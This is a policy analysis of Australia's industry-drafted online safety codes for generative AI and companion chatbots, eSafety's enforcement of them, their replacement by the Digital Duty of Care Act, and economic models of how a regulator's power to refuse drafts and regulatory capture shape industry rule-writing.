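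The code does not tie tiers to specific numbers of users. One factor is whether a "significant number" of children are likely to use the service, but the code does not specify whether 8,000 is significant or whether the share of users matters more than the total. The company might reasonably rate the risk as high for sexual descriptions, moderate for self-harm and low for violence, which would put its service in Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3 respectively.

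The simplest response is to check users' ages before they can enter the app at all, which satisfies the main duty for both sexual and self-harm material. Alternatively, the company could require an age check only for a sexual mode and give everyone else a restricted version. It would then need filters that reliably keep sexual material out of that version, as well as the Tier 2 blocking and testing for self-harm. Under either design, it also needs the reporting and complaints tools, trained staff and safety page.

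These duties began on 9 March 2026, but the common terms allowed some leeway. A company had until 9 September 2026 to finish its first risk assessment. It could skip the assessment by placing itself in Tier 1, provided it did so before the code took effect and notified eSafety by 9 March. If it had reasonable grounds for not complying fully, such as major engineering work, it could avoid a breach by satisfying eSafety that it was working towards compliance by 9 September. Under the common terms, a company's tier ultimately depends on the code's objective criteria, so its self-assessment is not conclusive.

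### Industry's code compared with the regulator's standard

The same app may also have to follow the standard, eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). Like the code, it has a category for high impact generative AI, with a similar exception for immaterial risk, but it does not sort those services into tiers. Nearly all of its duties apply regardless of how many users a service has. The exception is a yearly programme of investment in safety technology, which a generative AI service must run only if it averages at least 1,000,000 monthly users in Australia.

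| Subject | Industry's code, 2025 | Regulator's standard, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty on high impact generative AI | Keep children away from restricted material, by age checks or, in Tier 2, by blocking it | Prevent outputs containing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material for everyone |
| Testing models | One part of an option in Tier 2 | Required of every high impact service |
| Detection | No specified places to look | Automatic detection of child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs |
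| Identifying AI outputs | No duty | Systems that distinguish material the model has generated |
| Model distribution platforms | Tell customers to obey the law and act on breaches | Also require uploaders to reduce the risk of a model generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and act when a model is used for it |
| Content of compliance reports | Steps taken, any risk assessment and why the steps are appropriate | Also the amount of illegal material found, numbers of complaints and, for generative AI, numbers of Australian users |

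The standard is more demanding, but much of the difference comes from the subject matter. A regulator can reasonably ban AI-generated child abuse material for everyone while leaving legal pornography available to adults. The comparison therefore doesn't reliably show who drafts stricter rules.

Some of the wording allows a better comparison, because the drafters of the code reused part of the standard. The blocking option in Tier 2 repeats three of the standard's requirements almost word for word: prevent the outputs, test the models regularly, and adjust them promptly after testing. But the code changes the standard's "systems, processes and technologies" to "systems, processes and/or technologies". Industry had made the same change to the investment duty in the first-round social media code. The code also lets a company avoid these three requirements by checking ages instead.

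The code is more specific about age checks and the kinds of material a company must assess, while the standard is more specific about what the company must do to the model. The regulator's standard is weak in places too. Many of its duties require only "appropriate" action, which depends partly on whether the action is proportionate to the risk. It also allows providers that lack full control over their models to rely on whatever other safeguards are available. The associations copied that allowance into their code.

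An age check is the easiest duty to verify from outside, because an investigator can open the website and see whether one appears, though it is harder to tell whether the check works. An investigator can hardly verify duties to test and adjust a model without the company's records, so reports made under the standard are more useful for those duties. eSafety can compare the figures for illegal material and complaints from year to year, but from a company's explanation of why it thinks its steps are appropriate, eSafety mostly learns how the company reasons.

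### Broad duties and imperfect age checks

In *Phase 2 Online Safety Codes*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs contrasts the first round's clear prohibitions with the second round's general duty to assess risk and decide which steps are "reasonable". The common terms are indeed open-ended. A company must be able to show that its steps are reasonable given its size, its capabilities, users' privacy, freedom of expression and other factors. In some cases it may conclude that taking no steps is appropriate.

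The code also applies broadly, because its reach depends on what a model can produce rather than what the company intends. eSafety responds that the high impact category is meant for services without appropriate safeguards, and that setting outcomes lets companies meet them in different ways. That is a fair defence of flexible duties, but the provider of a well-protected general-purpose chatbot still cannot be sure that its remaining risk is small enough to keep it out of the category.

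The age checks raise separate problems of privacy and reliability. HSF Kramer notes that people have already raised concerns about age verification and estimation in the privacy regulator's consultation on a children's privacy code. The common terms require companies to consider accuracy but set no minimum. Under those terms, the fact that users get around a check is not proof alone that the check was inappropriate. Confirmation by a parent is acceptable, although a website may struggle to tell whether the person confirming is really the parent.

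eSafety's main reply is that the previous system plainly failed. According to eSafety, 80 per cent of Australian children aged 8 to 12 were using social media, even though most services set a minimum age of 13. Among surveyed children of those ages with their own accounts, 80 per cent had never had an account shut down because of their age. On privacy, eSafety points out that companies must consider whether a check complies with privacy law and whether its effect on privacy is proportionate. It also says that the codes offer less intrusive measures where these are an effective alternative.

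These figures are strong evidence against relying on users to state their own age, but they do not show how well the replacements work. The code requires companies to test their checks over time, and eSafety encourages them to choose independently certified methods. But without a minimum accuracy requirement, a company could find in testing that many children get through and still argue that its system was appropriate.

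### Enforcement against AI providers

eSafety has acted against AI providers for breaches of the standard and of the code, and it has also used a power to demand information that does not depend on either. The earliest of these actions was under the standard. In September 2025, as eSafety's *Formal warning* (2025) records, Inman Grant warned an unnamed company that several of its generative AI services had broken the standard. She chose a warning, although a standard would have let her go straight to court for a penalty.

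In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to four companion providers (Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi) asking how they were meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a government list of steps that online services should take. eSafety did not accuse them of breaching a code, and the chatbot codes had not yet taken effect. MinterEllison's *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies* explains that companies have no enforceable duty to meet the expectations but must answer eSafety's questions about them. eSafety warned that failure to answer could bring penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

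eSafety issued its notice to Chai on 16 October 2025 and its interim findings on 23 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research* (2026). eSafety said that by then three of the four companies had made substantial changes. Character.AI had introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat from its service for under-18s. Chub AI had withdrawn from the country. Chai had started requiring a paid subscription to chat with its companions. The codes took effect during the same period, so it is hard to say how much the companies were responding to eSafety's questions and how much they were preparing for the new duties.

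Inman Grant said, in Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*, that the notices also showed most of the companies did not automatically refer users to support when they detected self-harm or suicide in a chat. She has said that the codes require chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information. For a stand-alone app, however, the code expressly requires the provider to give this information only through the Tier 1 safety page, which lists counselling contacts. It does not expressly require the chatbot to offer help during the conversation, when a user in distress is most likely to see it.

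eSafety first enforced the code itself in May 2026, two months after it took effect. It directed one of Australia's most popular "nudify" services, which turn photographs of real people into sexually explicit fakes, to improve its protections for children within 14 days. The service had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month, according to Digital Watch's *Australia’s regulator targets AI-nudify platform over child safety and deepfake risks*. eSafety (2026) said the action showed it would be firm with high-risk services unwilling to cooperate. The direction carried no fine because it was the first step in enforcing a code.

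eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026) from that month appears to concern the same service. In it, eSafety found that an unnamed Tier 1 provider had no appropriate age checks before users could generate pornography or before they could view it. Another *Direction to comply* (2026), from June, cited the same two measures. These measures protect children who might visit a nudify site, but not the people in the photographs. An operator could comply by keeping children out and still let adults make fake sexual images of others, unless another law stopped it.

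The May case was also easy to classify. The direction relied on the clause that automatically puts a service in Tier 1 if its main purpose is to generate certain kinds of material, so there was no self-assessment to dispute. A companion app that had rated itself Tier 2, or a general-purpose chatbot whose provider considered its risk immaterial, would be a harder test. eSafety can ask such companies for their reasons at any time, though it can't request full compliance reports until 2027. It has already enforced the clause on risk profiles under the messaging code. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists a breach by a provider whose name it withheld on public safety grounds.

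## Why did Australia vote to replace its registered codes?

The government had already announced the law that would replace the chatbot code when eSafety issued its first directions under the code in May and June 2026. Parliament passed that law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026. It gives online services a general duty to keep people safe, whereas the codes set rules about particular kinds of content. The main argument for the change was that the 2021 Act allowed any code to cover too little. Complaints about industry drafting the codes played a smaller part.

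### What the Rickard review recommended

In November 2023 the government brought forward a statutory review of the Online Safety Act by a year and appointed a former regulator, Delia Rickard, to run it. She finished in October 2024, and the government tabled her report in February 2025. In *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, Rickard (2024) accepted that the existing approach, including the codes and standards, had "helped many" people but found that it could not cope with the scale of the problems online.

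She attributed much of this to incentives. Platforms earn money by keeping people online and showing them advertisements, and sensational content often holds their attention. Platforms therefore tend to introduce safety measures late and under public pressure. Her example was sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish someone's intimate images. Meta had just announced measures against it, about a decade after the problem emerged, and they did not cover all of its services.

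Rickard's main recommendation was a single duty of care, which she compared to the duty in workplace safety law. Every service would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The largest and riskiest services would also have to assess their risks at least once a year, act on what they found, measure whether their actions worked and report to the regulator. Companies would have to address foreseeable dangers even if no code covered them, and eSafety could take action against those that failed to.

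Codes would remain, but the regulator would write them instead of industry. The Commissioner would write a code when she saw a need for one, perhaps because of a poor industry practice or at industry's request, and would consult companies, civil society, academics and other regulators on the draft. Parliament would have 15 sitting days to move to disallow it. This would end the odd arrangement in which Parliament could reject the regulator's rules but not industry's.

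Rickard wanted to move the drafting from industry to the regulator because the process would be quicker and would spare the industry associations a good deal of work. She did not give weak industry rules as a reason. She noted that the first-round codes and standards already included risk assessments, and suggested that the new scheme could borrow the risk factors in the registered social media code. She also encouraged eSafety and industry to finish the second round, then under way.

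### The case against industry drafting

The associations themselves supplied much of the evidence that drafting was a burden, mainly through DIGI's complaint to the review about the 120-day minimum. Small companies may do less of the work, but they also have less influence. Karen Lee found, for example, that many small telecommunications firms had taken no part in drafting their 2019 consumer code.

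Public-interest groups could spend weeks on a submission and then have no part in the exchanges that decided the wording, because in both rounds eSafety and the associations kept changing the drafts after the main public consultation had closed. Reset.Tech Australia's complaint about the least able participant concerned both the content of the codes and the process. Lee and Derek Wilding had also pointed out that nobody had comprehensively reviewed the registration conditions, which included the rules on consultation.

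The prediction that a regulator would be quicker is less certain. eSafety took almost 13 months to register its own two standards after refusing industry's drafts, even though it had those drafts to work from. Most of the codes took about 14 months from the formal notices. In the first round, eSafety's review of industry's drafts and the associations' rewriting took up about half of that time. A regulator that wrote the rules itself would avoid this back-and-forth, but would have to start without industry's draft.

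DIGI praised the first round of codes but complained about the timetable. When the duty of care was publicly debated in November 2024, DIGI said its members represented some of the safest sections of the internet, according to The New Daily (2024). This implies that the worst problems lie elsewhere, which is fair for nudify services, since no mainstream trade association is likely to represent them. It is less convincing for file storage, because the draft that the regulator refused would have exempted services run by DIGI members, including Apple and Google, from looking for known child abuse material.

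### The government's answer

The Australian Government replied to the review on 14 April 2026. Its *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) supported the duty of care and higher penalties. It rejected Rickard's proposal to put every service used by more than 10 per cent of Australians in the top tier, because the duty would apply to all services in proportion to their risk.

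The government supported regulator-written codes only "in principle", a label for recommendations whose aim it liked but which it might pursue by other means or needed to consider further. It explained that the duty "may be supported by rules made by Government", subject to scrutiny by Parliament. This meant that someone other than the Commissioner might write them.

After a further policy paper in May, the government published a draft bill on 8 September. Comments closed on 22 September, according to the law firm Mallesons. The public had two weeks to comment on the whole bill, although the 2021 Act required industry to allow at least 30 days for a single code.

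### Who writes the detail

The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) requires anyone responsible for an online service to ensure "a safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable. The services covered include those that let people generate material with AI and share it through another online service.

A safe environment is one that protects everyone from "seriously harmful" material and conduct, such as child abuse material, threats of violence and encouragement of suicide. It also protects children from a longer list that includes pornography and bullying, and from harmful design features.

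Each provider must write a risk assessment that identifies all reasonably foreseeable risks and the people they might affect, estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and records the provider's measures and why the provider expects them to work. The provider must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before any change that could add new risks. It must keep each assessment for six years and give it to the Commissioner within 30 days of a request.

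The draft repeals the whole of Division 7, which removes the industry codes, the regulator-made standards and the Commissioner's fallback power. It does not replace them with the mandatory codes that Rickard proposed. The Commissioner may publish guidelines "to assist" companies, but the communications minister gets most of the power to make binding rules on the scope of the duty.

| | Codes and standards under the 2021 Act | Rickard's proposal, 2024 | Draft bill, September 2026 |
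|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a general duty? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which harms count? | Material that the classification system would ban or restrict | Five broad categories in the Act | Lists in the Act, which the minister can extend |
| Who writes the detailed rules? | Industry associations, or the Commissioner if their draft fails | The Commissioner | The minister for exemptions, extra harms and user controls; the Commissioner for risk assessments and complaints |
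| Can Parliament disallow them? | Standards only | Yes | Yes |

Before adding a harm or exempting a service, the minister must ask for the Commissioner's advice and consider it, but need not follow it. The minister can require services to offer particular user controls, such as a way to change what a feed recommends, without asking for advice. The Commissioner's own power to make rules mostly covers procedure, such as the form of a risk assessment and the benchmarks a company must use in it.

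The draft makes enforcement more direct. A company that broke an industry code faced a penalty only if it then ignored a direction to comply. Under the draft, a company can face a penalty simply for failing in the duty, although the Commissioner can choose to send a warning or a direction first.

### The Act that Parliament passed

The bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, after the government made a deal with the Greens. According to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), the Greens' amendments raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. Rickard had recommended a 5 per cent penalty, and in April the government had listed her recommendation as supported, but its September draft used a fixed maximum. Faisal (2026) reports in *Australia Passes Digital Duty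 of Care Law* that the maximum is now A$109.2 million or the 5 per cent figure, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with global revenue above about A$2.2 billion.

Faisal also reports that the Act does not let companies consider the cost of a measure when deciding what is appropriate. The September draft let them consider whether the cost was "grossly disproportionate to the risk". Industry's second-round codes were more lenient still, because a company could cite its size and capabilities. Under the Act, a small provider may have to rely on an exemption if a safety measure is technically possible but ruinously expensive. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the communications minister, Anika Wells, has said the law will not cover low-risk small businesses.

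The law kept the annual risk assessments and users' control over recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that people will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds. The law also lets people sue a platform for harm caused by a breach, so courts may interpret the duty in cases that the Commissioner would never have brought.

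The duty starts 12 months after royal assent, according to Faisal. The September draft repealed the codes and standards on the day the duty began. On that timetable, they remain enforceable until at least late November 2027. eSafety can keep issuing directions under them, and from March 2027 it can demand full compliance reports from chatbot providers. The chatbot code came into force 20 months after the formal notice, and would then stay in force for about another 20 months.

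Some of the new powers would take effect much sooner. Under the draft, from the day after royal assent, the Commissioner could order app stores and search engines to remove nudify apps and links to them.

### Why Rickard did not want codes to be safe harbours

The question of a safe harbour barely arose under the 2021 Act because the Act put no general duty of care on companies. A company that followed its code had usually met its enforceable duties on the subject the code covered. When a law contains both a broad duty and a detailed code, Parliament has to decide whether following the code is enough to satisfy the duty.

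Rickard thought that following a code should not give a company a safe harbour. People find better ways to protect users after a code is written and before it is reviewed, and she did not want the law to discourage companies from adopting them. Suppose a code tells services to compare uploads with a list of known abuse images, and a year later someone develops a reliable tool for finding abuse images that are not on the list. A safe harbour would let a company ignore the tool until the regulator revised the code, whereas otherwise the regulator could argue that using the tool was a reasonable step.

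She also saw that a mandatory code can obstruct progress even when it is not a safe harbour, because a better method may break the code's terms. She proposed that the company consult the regulator, which would have the power to approve the change. That might work for a few large companies with new techniques, but it would bring back some of the case-by-case approval that Braithwaite's scheme involved.

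The argument for a safe harbour is that it gives companies certainty. Without one, a company could pay for every measure in a code and still face a very large penalty because a court later decided that it should have done more. Following the code would presumably be good evidence that the company had taken reasonable steps, but it would not be conclusive.

The government's draft contains neither mandatory codes nor a safe harbour, so it avoids the choice. The Commissioner's guidelines could still matter in court. What is reasonably practicable depends partly on what a company "ought reasonably to know" about ways of reducing a risk, and published guidelines are an obvious place to learn about them. Ignoring the guidelines may hurt a company's case more than following them would help it.

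### Objections to the new discretion

The opposition Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* argued mainly that the draft gave the communications minister too much power, and also that it did too little to protect free speech and journalism. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. The codes should be gone by then, so repealing the law without replacing it would leave neither the codes nor the duty of care in force.

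David Brat, the US ambassador, objected that vaguely defined harms and very large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. His concern is reasonable, because a platform that is unsure whether a post counts as harmful risks a penalty if it leaves the post up and usually risks much less if it takes it down.

Johnson and Ambrose (2026), of an American technology think tank, raised related concerns in their submission to the Senate inquiry, *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*. They objected to broad definitions, to enforcement powers that they considered unchecked and a threat to encryption, and to private lawsuits, which they expected to be frivolous. They wanted rules aimed narrowly at demonstrable harms, with clear obligations. Detailed codes are one way to make obligations clear, and the new law gives them up.

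The wording of the Australian Government's September draft supports some of this criticism. Its list of material harmful to children included anything promoting "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality", and the minister could add any other material if satisfied that it might harm children. The test of what is reasonably practicable mentioned privacy and cost but not freedom of expression, which companies were meant to consider under industry's own codes.

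The government did make changes. According to So, the bill amended the definition of hostile attitudes, and Wells said it was aimed at content promoting violence and hatred of women, not at people who disagree with feminism. The version that reached the Senate also had a category of "excluded material". The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses public health, public interest and religious material in relation to this category.

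Critics have a stronger case against the breadth of the harms covered than against having government do the drafting. Parliament can disallow the minister's rules, but it had no power to reject industry's codes, which also restricted access to lawful material. However, a minister has political reasons to restrict some kinds of speech that a trade association does not, and a government with a majority in both houses could usually prevent disallowance.

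### Industry drafting and the limits of the 2021 Act

The draft repealed the Commissioner's own standards as well as the industry codes, which suggests that industry drafting was not the main problem. If it had been, Parliament could have kept the standards and told her to write the rest of the rules herself. The standards were stricter than the codes in several ways, but the 2021 Act tied both to the classification system for films and games. Rickard found that industry and eSafety agreed that this system no longer suited eSafety's work.

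A companion chatbot, for example, could produce none of the five kinds of material the AI code restricts and still encourage a lonely child to depend on it instead of on other people. According to Faisal, the new law specifically covers AI material that simulates emotional intimacy and encourages this kind of dependence.

Nudify services are another example, because even the strictest age checks do not protect the people in the photographs. Under the September draft, harm counts whether or not the person harmed uses the service.

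The new law also has limits. According to a commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the duty to assess risks could conceivably extend to any type of risk, but in practice it probably will not reach risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights, because the draft defines a safe online environment in terms of harmful content and conduct. The same definition leaves out much of frontier AI safety. The draft's list of serious harms covers a chatbot that gives instructions for a crime, but it includes nothing about protecting a model from theft or keeping it under human control.

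Parliament voted on a package of broader duties, higher penalties and private lawsuits, so its vote is weak evidence of whether members thought the associations had drafted the codes badly. The drafts themselves are better evidence about industry drafting, particularly those that offered less than some large companies had already promised voluntarily. The new scheme also will not test Rickard's prediction that a regulator could write codes faster, unless a later amendment gives the Commissioner the power to write them.

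## How does the power to refuse a draft change what industry writes?

Some of the Australian drafts offered less than large companies had already promised voluntarily. An association that drafts this way may be estimating how little the regulator will accept. In one economic model of that estimate, the regulator's right to refuse matters less than what happens after a refusal.

### Take it or leave it

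Romer and Rosenthal built the model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) to explain public spending. At the time, 22 American states put local school taxes and budgets to a referendum. An official such as a school superintendent typically proposed the budget, and voters could only approve or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal called whoever controls the proposal the agenda setter, and assumed that this person wanted as large a budget as possible. Even if most voters preferred a smaller budget, they had to choose between the proposal and the fall-back position, which is whatever the law provides if the vote fails.

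The worse the fall-back position, the more the setter can ask for. Oregon let each school district raise a limited amount without a vote, under a formula tied to its spending in 1916. In many districts the formula allowed nothing, so voters who rejected a budget risked having no local money for schools. Romer and Rosenthal therefore expected these districts to spend more than similar districts with a generous allowance. They concluded that most voters could be better off if officials could levy some tax without a vote, because officials could no longer threaten them with having no local money.

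In co-regulation, industry is the setter and the regulator takes the voters' place. Industry usually wants weaker rules rather than a bigger budget, but the reasoning is the same. The best draft for industry is the weakest one that the regulator would rather accept than refuse.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose the strictness of a code runs from 0, meaning no rules, to 100. Industry wants 20 and the regulator wants 80. Each side's loss is the distance between the code's strictness and the level it wants, so a code of 50 would give each side a loss of 30.

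Suppose first that the regulator can refuse a draft but has no fallback power. A refusal leaves strictness at 0, a loss of 80 for the regulator. Any draft is better than that, so industry writes a code with its preferred strictness of 20, and the regulator accepts it.

Now suppose the regulator can impose a standard of 80, but the delay and effort of doing so are as bad for it as losing 25 points of strictness. It will accept any draft with a strictness of 55 or above, so industry drafts 55. If the delay and effort are only as bad as losing 10 points, industry has to draft 70.

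| Regulator's powers | Regulator's loss if it refuses | Industry's draft | Regulator's loss if it accepts | Industry's loss if the regulator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can refuse, but has no fallback power | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Can impose 80 at a cost of 25 | 25 | 55 | 25 | 35 |
| Can impose 80 at a cost of 10 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 50 |

Industry takes the regulator's fallback power into account while drafting, so the regulator never has to use it in this example. But the regulator gains nothing from having industry do the work. It loses 25 under industry's draft standard of 55, the same as if it had written the rules itself. Industry gets the whole benefit, because it loses 35 under its own draft instead of 60 under an imposed standard of 80.

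The public may do worse than the regulator, because some of the 25 might be staff time or the embarrassment of a public dispute, which matter much more to officials than to the people the code protects. If the public also wants 80 and bears only part of the 25, it would be better off with a refusal than with a code of 55. This is a reason to give a regulator its own drafting staff, or to have it prepare a standard before industry's draft arrives. Either would make refusing easier and so improve the drafts.

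DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, found something similar for financial bodies that police their own members, as the New York Stock Exchange did. They modelled how often such a body would investigate fraud, not how it would write rules. Without government oversight, the body investigates less often than customers would choose. If the government threatens to investigate as well, the body investigates just often enough to keep the government from doing so.

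Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, tested this in a laboratory, with participants playing the self-regulator and the government. In the main version, the self-regulator could set the chance of an investigation at zero, 32 per cent or 67 per cent. At 32 per cent, it would earn 17 points if the government stayed out, but the government would do better by investigating too, which would cut the self-regulator's earnings to 10. At 67 per cent, the government had no reason to investigate, and the self-regulator earned 11. The results supported the theory.

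Van Koten (2015), in a later paper also called *Self-regulatory organizations under the shadow of governmental oversight*, found that the theoretical result depends on how the government and the self-regulator interact. In the original model, the government acts last, after seeing what the self-regulator has done. In the Australian scheme, too, the Commissioner decided only after seeing a draft.

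### When industry would rather be refused

The illustration does not yet include the value of delay to industry. Suppose that the regulator still loses 25 by imposing a standard, and that industry gains 30 from operating without rules while the regulator writes it. Industry then loses 60 minus 30, or 30, from a refusal. That is less than the 35 it would lose under an accepted draft of 55, so industry prefers a refusal and can get one by submitting a draft that has no chance of approval.

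The two sides could not resolve this by negotiating, because industry would now agree to a strictness of 50 at most, and the regulator would insist on at least 55. With these numbers, industry prefers refusal whenever it gains more from the wait than the regulator loses by refusing. So a government that reduces that loss without shortening the wait may get more refusals instead of stricter drafts. To avoid this, it could shorten the wait, or let the regulator impose temporary rules on the day it refuses a draft.

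In Australia, the refusals left storage and messaging services without binding rules for about a year after the first codes took effect. The delay benefited any company that disliked the detection duties, and the Act gave the Commissioner no way to reverse that benefit. This does not show that the associations wanted their drafts refused, since they revised both and had reason to prefer a code to a standard.

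### Drafts that a regulator can't judge

In the illustration, both sides know exactly how strict a draft is. A real regulator, however, might read that a chatbot provider will use "appropriate filters" and have little idea whether those filters stop most harmful answers or only the obvious ones.

Suppose the regulator can misjudge a draft by up to 15 points. Industry could write a code worth 40 that looks like 55, and the regulator would accept it, even though writing its own code would have been better. After accepting a few such drafts, the regulator might insist on drafts that look like 70. It would then refuse a draft that was actually worth 55, and an association that had drafted honestly would lose 60 instead of 35.

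A regulator could ask companies for the missing information, but they know how it will use their answers, which may affect what they tell it. According to Tai (2025), recent research has questioned the older assumption that government agencies can easily acquire the expertise that justifies their role. Agencies may need information from companies and have difficulty getting it. Companies can also supply so much information that only insiders can follow the argument and public-interest groups no longer have the resources to take part.

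### The case for letting industry draft

The same ignorance is the main argument for industry drafting. The illustration assumes that the regulator can write a workable standard of 80 by itself, and that any change in strictness that benefits industry is a loss for the regulator. In practice, a company may know of a rule that would protect people better and cost less than the one the regulator has in mind.

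Braithwaite gave the example of Australian slaughterhouses, where health officials wanted companies to wash the floors often to keep the meat clean, while safety officials wanted the floors dry because the workers carried knives. Neither side gave way. Braithwaite suggested that each slaughterhouse write its own floor-washing rules in consultation with its employees, who presumably knew when the floors were slippery or dirty.

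Braithwaite also expected companies to follow rules more willingly if they had written them. An executive at an international drug company had told him that catching faked research results was the health department's job, not the company's. Braithwaite hoped that a company would find it harder to take that attitude towards its own rules, but he conceded that it would be less committed to them if the agency had vetoed its first version. This weakens the argument where it matters most, for codes that improved only under threat of refusal, because industry did not entirely choose them. Reiss (2012) argues more broadly that close relations between regulators and industry can bring benefits, including better compliance.

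Stricter rules also don't always protect people better. Ayres and Braithwaite cite economic work showing that, beyond a certain point, tougher rules lead more companies to break them, because complying becomes more expensive than the likely penalty. A standard of 80 that half the industry ignores could protect fewer people than a code of 55 that nearly everyone follows. This is less likely if the penalties are large and the regulator collects them.

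Theory alone does not settle whether negotiated rules are better for the public. Economists have mostly studied this question using pollution agreements. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models a green lobby and a polluters' lobby competing to influence the legislature. In this model, agreements that improve on the status quo always emerge, and they are more efficient than the quota the legislature would otherwise impose. Hansen (1997) used a different family of models and could not rule out agreements that harm society and even raise industry's own costs. Giving the legislature an effective veto made such agreements less likely but did not eliminate them.

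### Regulatory capture

The regulator in the illustration wants 80 throughout, so it has not been captured. The results favour industry only because industry writes the draft and refusing it is costly. Capture would change what the regulator wants. Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, models it this way, with industry shifting a policymaker's preferences through costly effort. If industry persuaded the regulator to want 60 instead of 80, and imposing a standard still cost 25, the regulator would accept a draft of 35.

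The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture. He wrote in 1971 that the state's power is a "potential resource or threat to every industry" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*). In his theory, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed mainly for its own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. He thought researchers should infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it.

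Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any rule benefits someone, so anyone who infers capture from who benefits will nearly always find someone to blame. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railroads. Olney expected the new railroad commission to come to share the industry's view as it aged. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

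Carpenter and Moss call regulation captured only when an industry repeatedly bends it away from the public interest through its own "intent and action". To prove capture, a researcher must say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it, and show that industry deliberately caused at least a good part of the move. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new scheme, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them.

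Industry drafting makes intent and action unusually easy to document, because the associations publish what they want. The other parts of a proof of capture remain difficult. A weak first draft is not capture if the regulator refuses it, and a weak final code might reflect an honest judgement about privacy or cost. If industry did influence such a code in its own favour, the result would probably be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies make rules less strict or less costly than the public interest requires. It would usually also be weak capture, because even a weakened code can be better than none.

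They also discuss cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. An official who spends a year negotiating with the same few associations could easily come to share their sense of what is feasible. Carpenter and Moss would still want proof that companies set out to produce that effect and that it harmed the public.

The evidence on the capture of individual officials is more reassuring than one might expect. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied Australian nursing home inspectors and found three kinds of captured attitude: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' problems in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes, and those who hoped for a job in it were more likely to identify or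 sympathise with it. But neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how tough they were in practice. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on the person, and that banning moves between regulator and industry would be a mistake.

They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, so an agency could become more lenient over time even if no one's views changed. Attitudes could matter more when an official decides whether a draft has "appropriate" safeguards, because that official has much more discretion than an inspector checking homes against standards set by someone else. In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) complain that both sides of the debate over such career moves still treat the revolving door as a single practice, and they favour an approach that depends on context.

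Ayres and Braithwaite go further and argue that some capture is good for the public. They borrow an example in which a factory and a pollution agency can each cooperate or not. If both cooperate, the factory uses an innovative method that removes 100 tons of sulphur and costs it $2 million. If neither does, the factory follows the letter of the rules, which removes only 75 tons and costs $3 million. The agency is tempted to let the factory install its new method and then demand the official equipment as well, which would remove 125 tons and cost the factory $4 million. A factory that expects this will not cooperate. If lobbying makes the agency care more about the factory's costs, the agency is less tempted to do this, and both sides can do better by cooperating.

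But lobbying can also make the agency tolerate cheating. The factory then removes 50 tons and spends $1 million, and the public is worse off. A regulator that approves codes therefore needs to be known for accepting good drafts as well as refusing bad ones. If an association made every change the regulator asked for and the regulator still imposed a standard, the association would have little reason to concede anything next time.

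### A seat for public-interest groups

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for harmful capture is "tripartism", which makes a public-interest group a full third party to regulation. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, join negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

Ayres and Braithwaite define such groups by whether they can contest a decision, whatever their motives. A trade union could take the role in workplace safety, an association of car rental firms in a dispute over the quality of cars, and flour millers in one over the price of wheat. Groups would compete for the role, and members could replace leaders who had grown too close to industry. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that a weak group gains little from legal rights alone, and say the state may have to pay for its technical experts.

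In the illustration, a well-funded group could warn the regulator that a draft that appears to be worth 55 is really worth 40. It could also write its own draft, ready for the regulator to adopt. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter's power comes from having the only proposal. If a rival text cut the cost of imposing a standard from 25 to 10, industry would have to raise its draft from 55 to 70. The Australian Act provided for consultation but allowed only bodies that represented industry to draft codes.

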